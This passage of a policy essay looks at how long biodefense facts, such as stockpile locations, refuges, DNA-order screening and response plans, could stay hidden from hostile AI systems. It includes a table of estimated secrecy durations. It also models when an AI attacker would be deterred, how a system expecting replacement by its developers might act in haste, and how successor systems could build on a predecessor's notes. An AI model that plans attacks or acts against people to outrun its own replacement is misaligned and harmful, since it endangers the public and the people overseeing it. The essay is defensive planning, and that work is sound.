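Biologists have some practice with this kind of secrecy. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published work in *Science* on weaknesses in screening software, after helping suppliers improve it. They gave the sensitive data to IBBIS, a nonprofit that decides which scientists may see it.

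Secrecy can sometimes make a defense such as screening easier to expand. RAND warns that several of its measures become less effective if the US acts alone. An encrypted list lets foreign suppliers screen their orders without being trusted with the list's contents. But independent scientists can't check the list for omissions, so a small group has to do it.

### Protected refuges

A refuge is a building or underground shelter where people can live behind sealed doors and breathe filtered air. Grossman reports in *Inside the vast underground bunkers ready to protect Helsinki from Putin* that Finland has about 50,500 civil defense shelters with room for 4.8 million people, roughly 85% of its population. They are mainly for war, although the one Grossman visited can be sealed against contaminated air.

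These shelters depend on the public knowing how to use them. People in Helsinki should be able to reach one within ten minutes, and the city tests its sirens every month. Dnews' *Η Φινλανδία πραγματοποιεί τη μεγαλύτερη άσκηση πολιτικής άμυνας στην Ευρώπη* describes a Finnish exercise in September 2026 where more than 2,000 people practiced using a shelter. One school taught its lessons there for a day.

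Finland also wants its enemies to know about its shelters. Večernji list's *Imaju 50 novih lokacija diljem grada*, which draws on The New York Times, reports that Helsinki gives tours to foreign journalists and diplomats. Pasi Raatikainen, a civil defense planner for the city, says it is telling possible enemies that it can protect people and that terror will not work. This is deterrence by denial, which hidden shelters could not provide.

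A small refuge for a few hundred essential workers would be easier to hide, because its users could practice in private and the public wouldn't need to find it. Builders, suppliers and neighbors might still notice, as neighbors of the Greenbrier bunker did, so a few years of secrecy seems more realistic today than the 34 years that bunker stayed secret.

### Response plans

A response plan sets out who makes decisions, what evidence they need, and who gets supplies first. Many people have to carry it out, which makes it harder to hide, although it has almost no physical footprint and doesn't require AI. According to Christie's presentation, the federal government stores products nobody can buy commercially, states store ordinary ones, and both store products that become scarce in emergencies. States need to know about this division to decide what to buy.

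Plans can leak within days. The US government's coronavirus response plan of March 13, 2020 was not for public release, but The New York Times reported its contents four days later. That month the newspaper also published a draft report on Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise in which federal and state officials practiced for an influenza pandemic. The draft was also not meant for the public, and it was about five months old when it was published.

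Both leaks happened when journalists were looking hard for these documents, so an ordinary plan in a quiet year might stay secret much longer. A plan known to only 20 officials might stay secret for years, but hospitals couldn't rehearse it. The best compromise is probably to give hospitals and states the parts they need and let only a small group know a few choices, such as which region receives supplies first.

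### Rough durations

Nobody has measured how long these secrets would last against AI systems. The durations below are the author's judgments, and the longer ones could easily be wrong by several years.

| Capability | Existence | Quantity and place | Performance | Rules of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | Months: large orders attract many suppliers | Quantity: months, because suppliers must know it. Place: one to three years, because warehouse staff know it | Not at all: approvals are public | Months: employers must prepare |
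| Air cleaning across a country | Not at all: the methods are public | Weeks: owners know what they install | Not at all: anyone can test the equipment | Not at all: building managers need instructions |
| Licensed vaccines and drugs | Not at all: approvals are public | Quantity: three to 12 months, because suppliers report sales. Place: one to three years, because contractors know it | Not at all: labels and trial results are public | Months: hospitals need most of the plan |
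| Candidates not yet in trials | One to three years: trials or a rival's discovery end the secret | One to three years: only a small team knows | One to three years: only the team has the data | Nothing to hide until there is a usable product |
| Sensors and sequencing | Months: hosts and laboratories know | One to two years: contractors have the records | Several years: a small team can test in private | Months: local officials must practice |
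| DNA-order screening | Not at all: customers encounter it | Not at all: suppliers advertise it | Public hazards: not at all. Encrypted additions: years, if operators limit queries | Weeks: customers see which orders raise questions |
| Refuges for the public | Not at all: residents must find them | Not at all: the same reason | Not at all: builders follow public standards | Not at all: people must practice |
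| Small refuge for essential staff | A few years: builders or neighbors may talk | A few years: the same reason | Several years: its users can test it in private | Several years: only its users need them |
| Response plans | Not at all: people expect a government to have one | Months: local agencies know their own staff and supplies | Unknown before an attack | Days to months if widely shared, years if only a few officials know |

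The "not at all" entries are the most reliable, because they follow from what the defense has to do. The entries of a year or more hold only if nobody puts the facts into an ordinary AI tool, which one hurried employee could do.

### Facts that nobody knows

Some facts about a defense are safe from AI systems because nobody knows them. Hacking cannot reveal how well TPOXX would treat smallpox in people, or how many office workers would still wear a respirator after three weeks. It also cannot reveal decisions that officials have not yet made.

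An AI system can still forecast what officials will decide. They left a long record of their decisions in 2020, and a system that had read all of it might predict their next decisions better than they could themselves. If they asked the same system for advice during an attack, it would also influence the decision it was predicting.

A government can make some choices harder to predict by leaving them partly to chance. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software that chose the times and places of checkpoints partly at random. Health officials could similarly draw lots on the day of an attack to decide which of several equally good warehouses would ship first. Even an AI system with access to the complete rule could not determine before the draw which warehouse would be chosen.

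Not knowing how well a defense works has a less certain effect on deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new defense would leave an attack with either a 10% or a 50% chance of success, and that both are equally likely as far as anyone knows. An AI system would estimate the chance at 30%. If it attacks only when its chance is above 40%, the uncertainty deters it, and a test that showed the true figure was 50% would remove that protection. If it attacks whenever its chance is above 20%, the uncertainty doesn't deter it, but a published result of 10% would deter it.

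Officials might therefore avoid testing a defense, but that would put the people who depend on it at risk. AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021) described a study that the stockpile's staff requested to learn how storage affected their masks. NIOSH collected about 4,000 masks from ten facilities and found substantial differences between some of them and models on the open market. Once someone has measured such a difference, an AI system can read or steal the result, but managers also know which masks to replace.

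### How long does a secret have to last?

A secret needs to last only as long as the decision it affects. If a vaccine factory closes for three months of repairs, the closure stops mattering to an attacker soon after the factory reopens. The usual delay before new facts enter a model's training could cover much of that period, at least for a model that can't search the web. Hiding a temporary weakness also avoids the usual harm to deterrence, because an AI system without this information will overestimate the defense.

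The period of secrecy needed may also be short if the AI is in a hurry, as Shulman suggested some systems might be. For example, an AI that expects its developers to replace it within a year can't spend five years investigating a stockpile.

A secret's odds depend heavily on how long it has to last. If it fails at a constant rate, as in Grimes's formula, and that rate is 0.2 a year (an invented figure), it has an 82% chance of lasting one year but only a 14% chance of lasting ten. A secret that is unlikely to last a decade could therefore still be quite good protection against a single system that would act soon.

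But the next system will face the same decision. It may also start with what its predecessor discovered, if the earlier system left notes or someone published the leak. A government that worries about AI for ten years would therefore need to keep the secret for all ten, unless it can change the fact it is hiding.

At the same rate, a fact that never changes would be exposed for an average of 5.7 of the ten years, because a leak is permanent. If officials changed the fact every year, making old leaks useless, the average would fall to about 0.9 years. Officials could change the order in which regions receive supplies, the positions of movable sensors, or some warehouse locations, but not how a respirator filters air or how an approved drug works in the body.

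Changing facts also has drawbacks. Moving a warehouse requires new contracts and reveals the address to new people, and hospitals can't practice a plan that changes every few months. A government would do best to change only the details the public never needs to know, and to keep the instructions for using a mask or finding a shelter the same.
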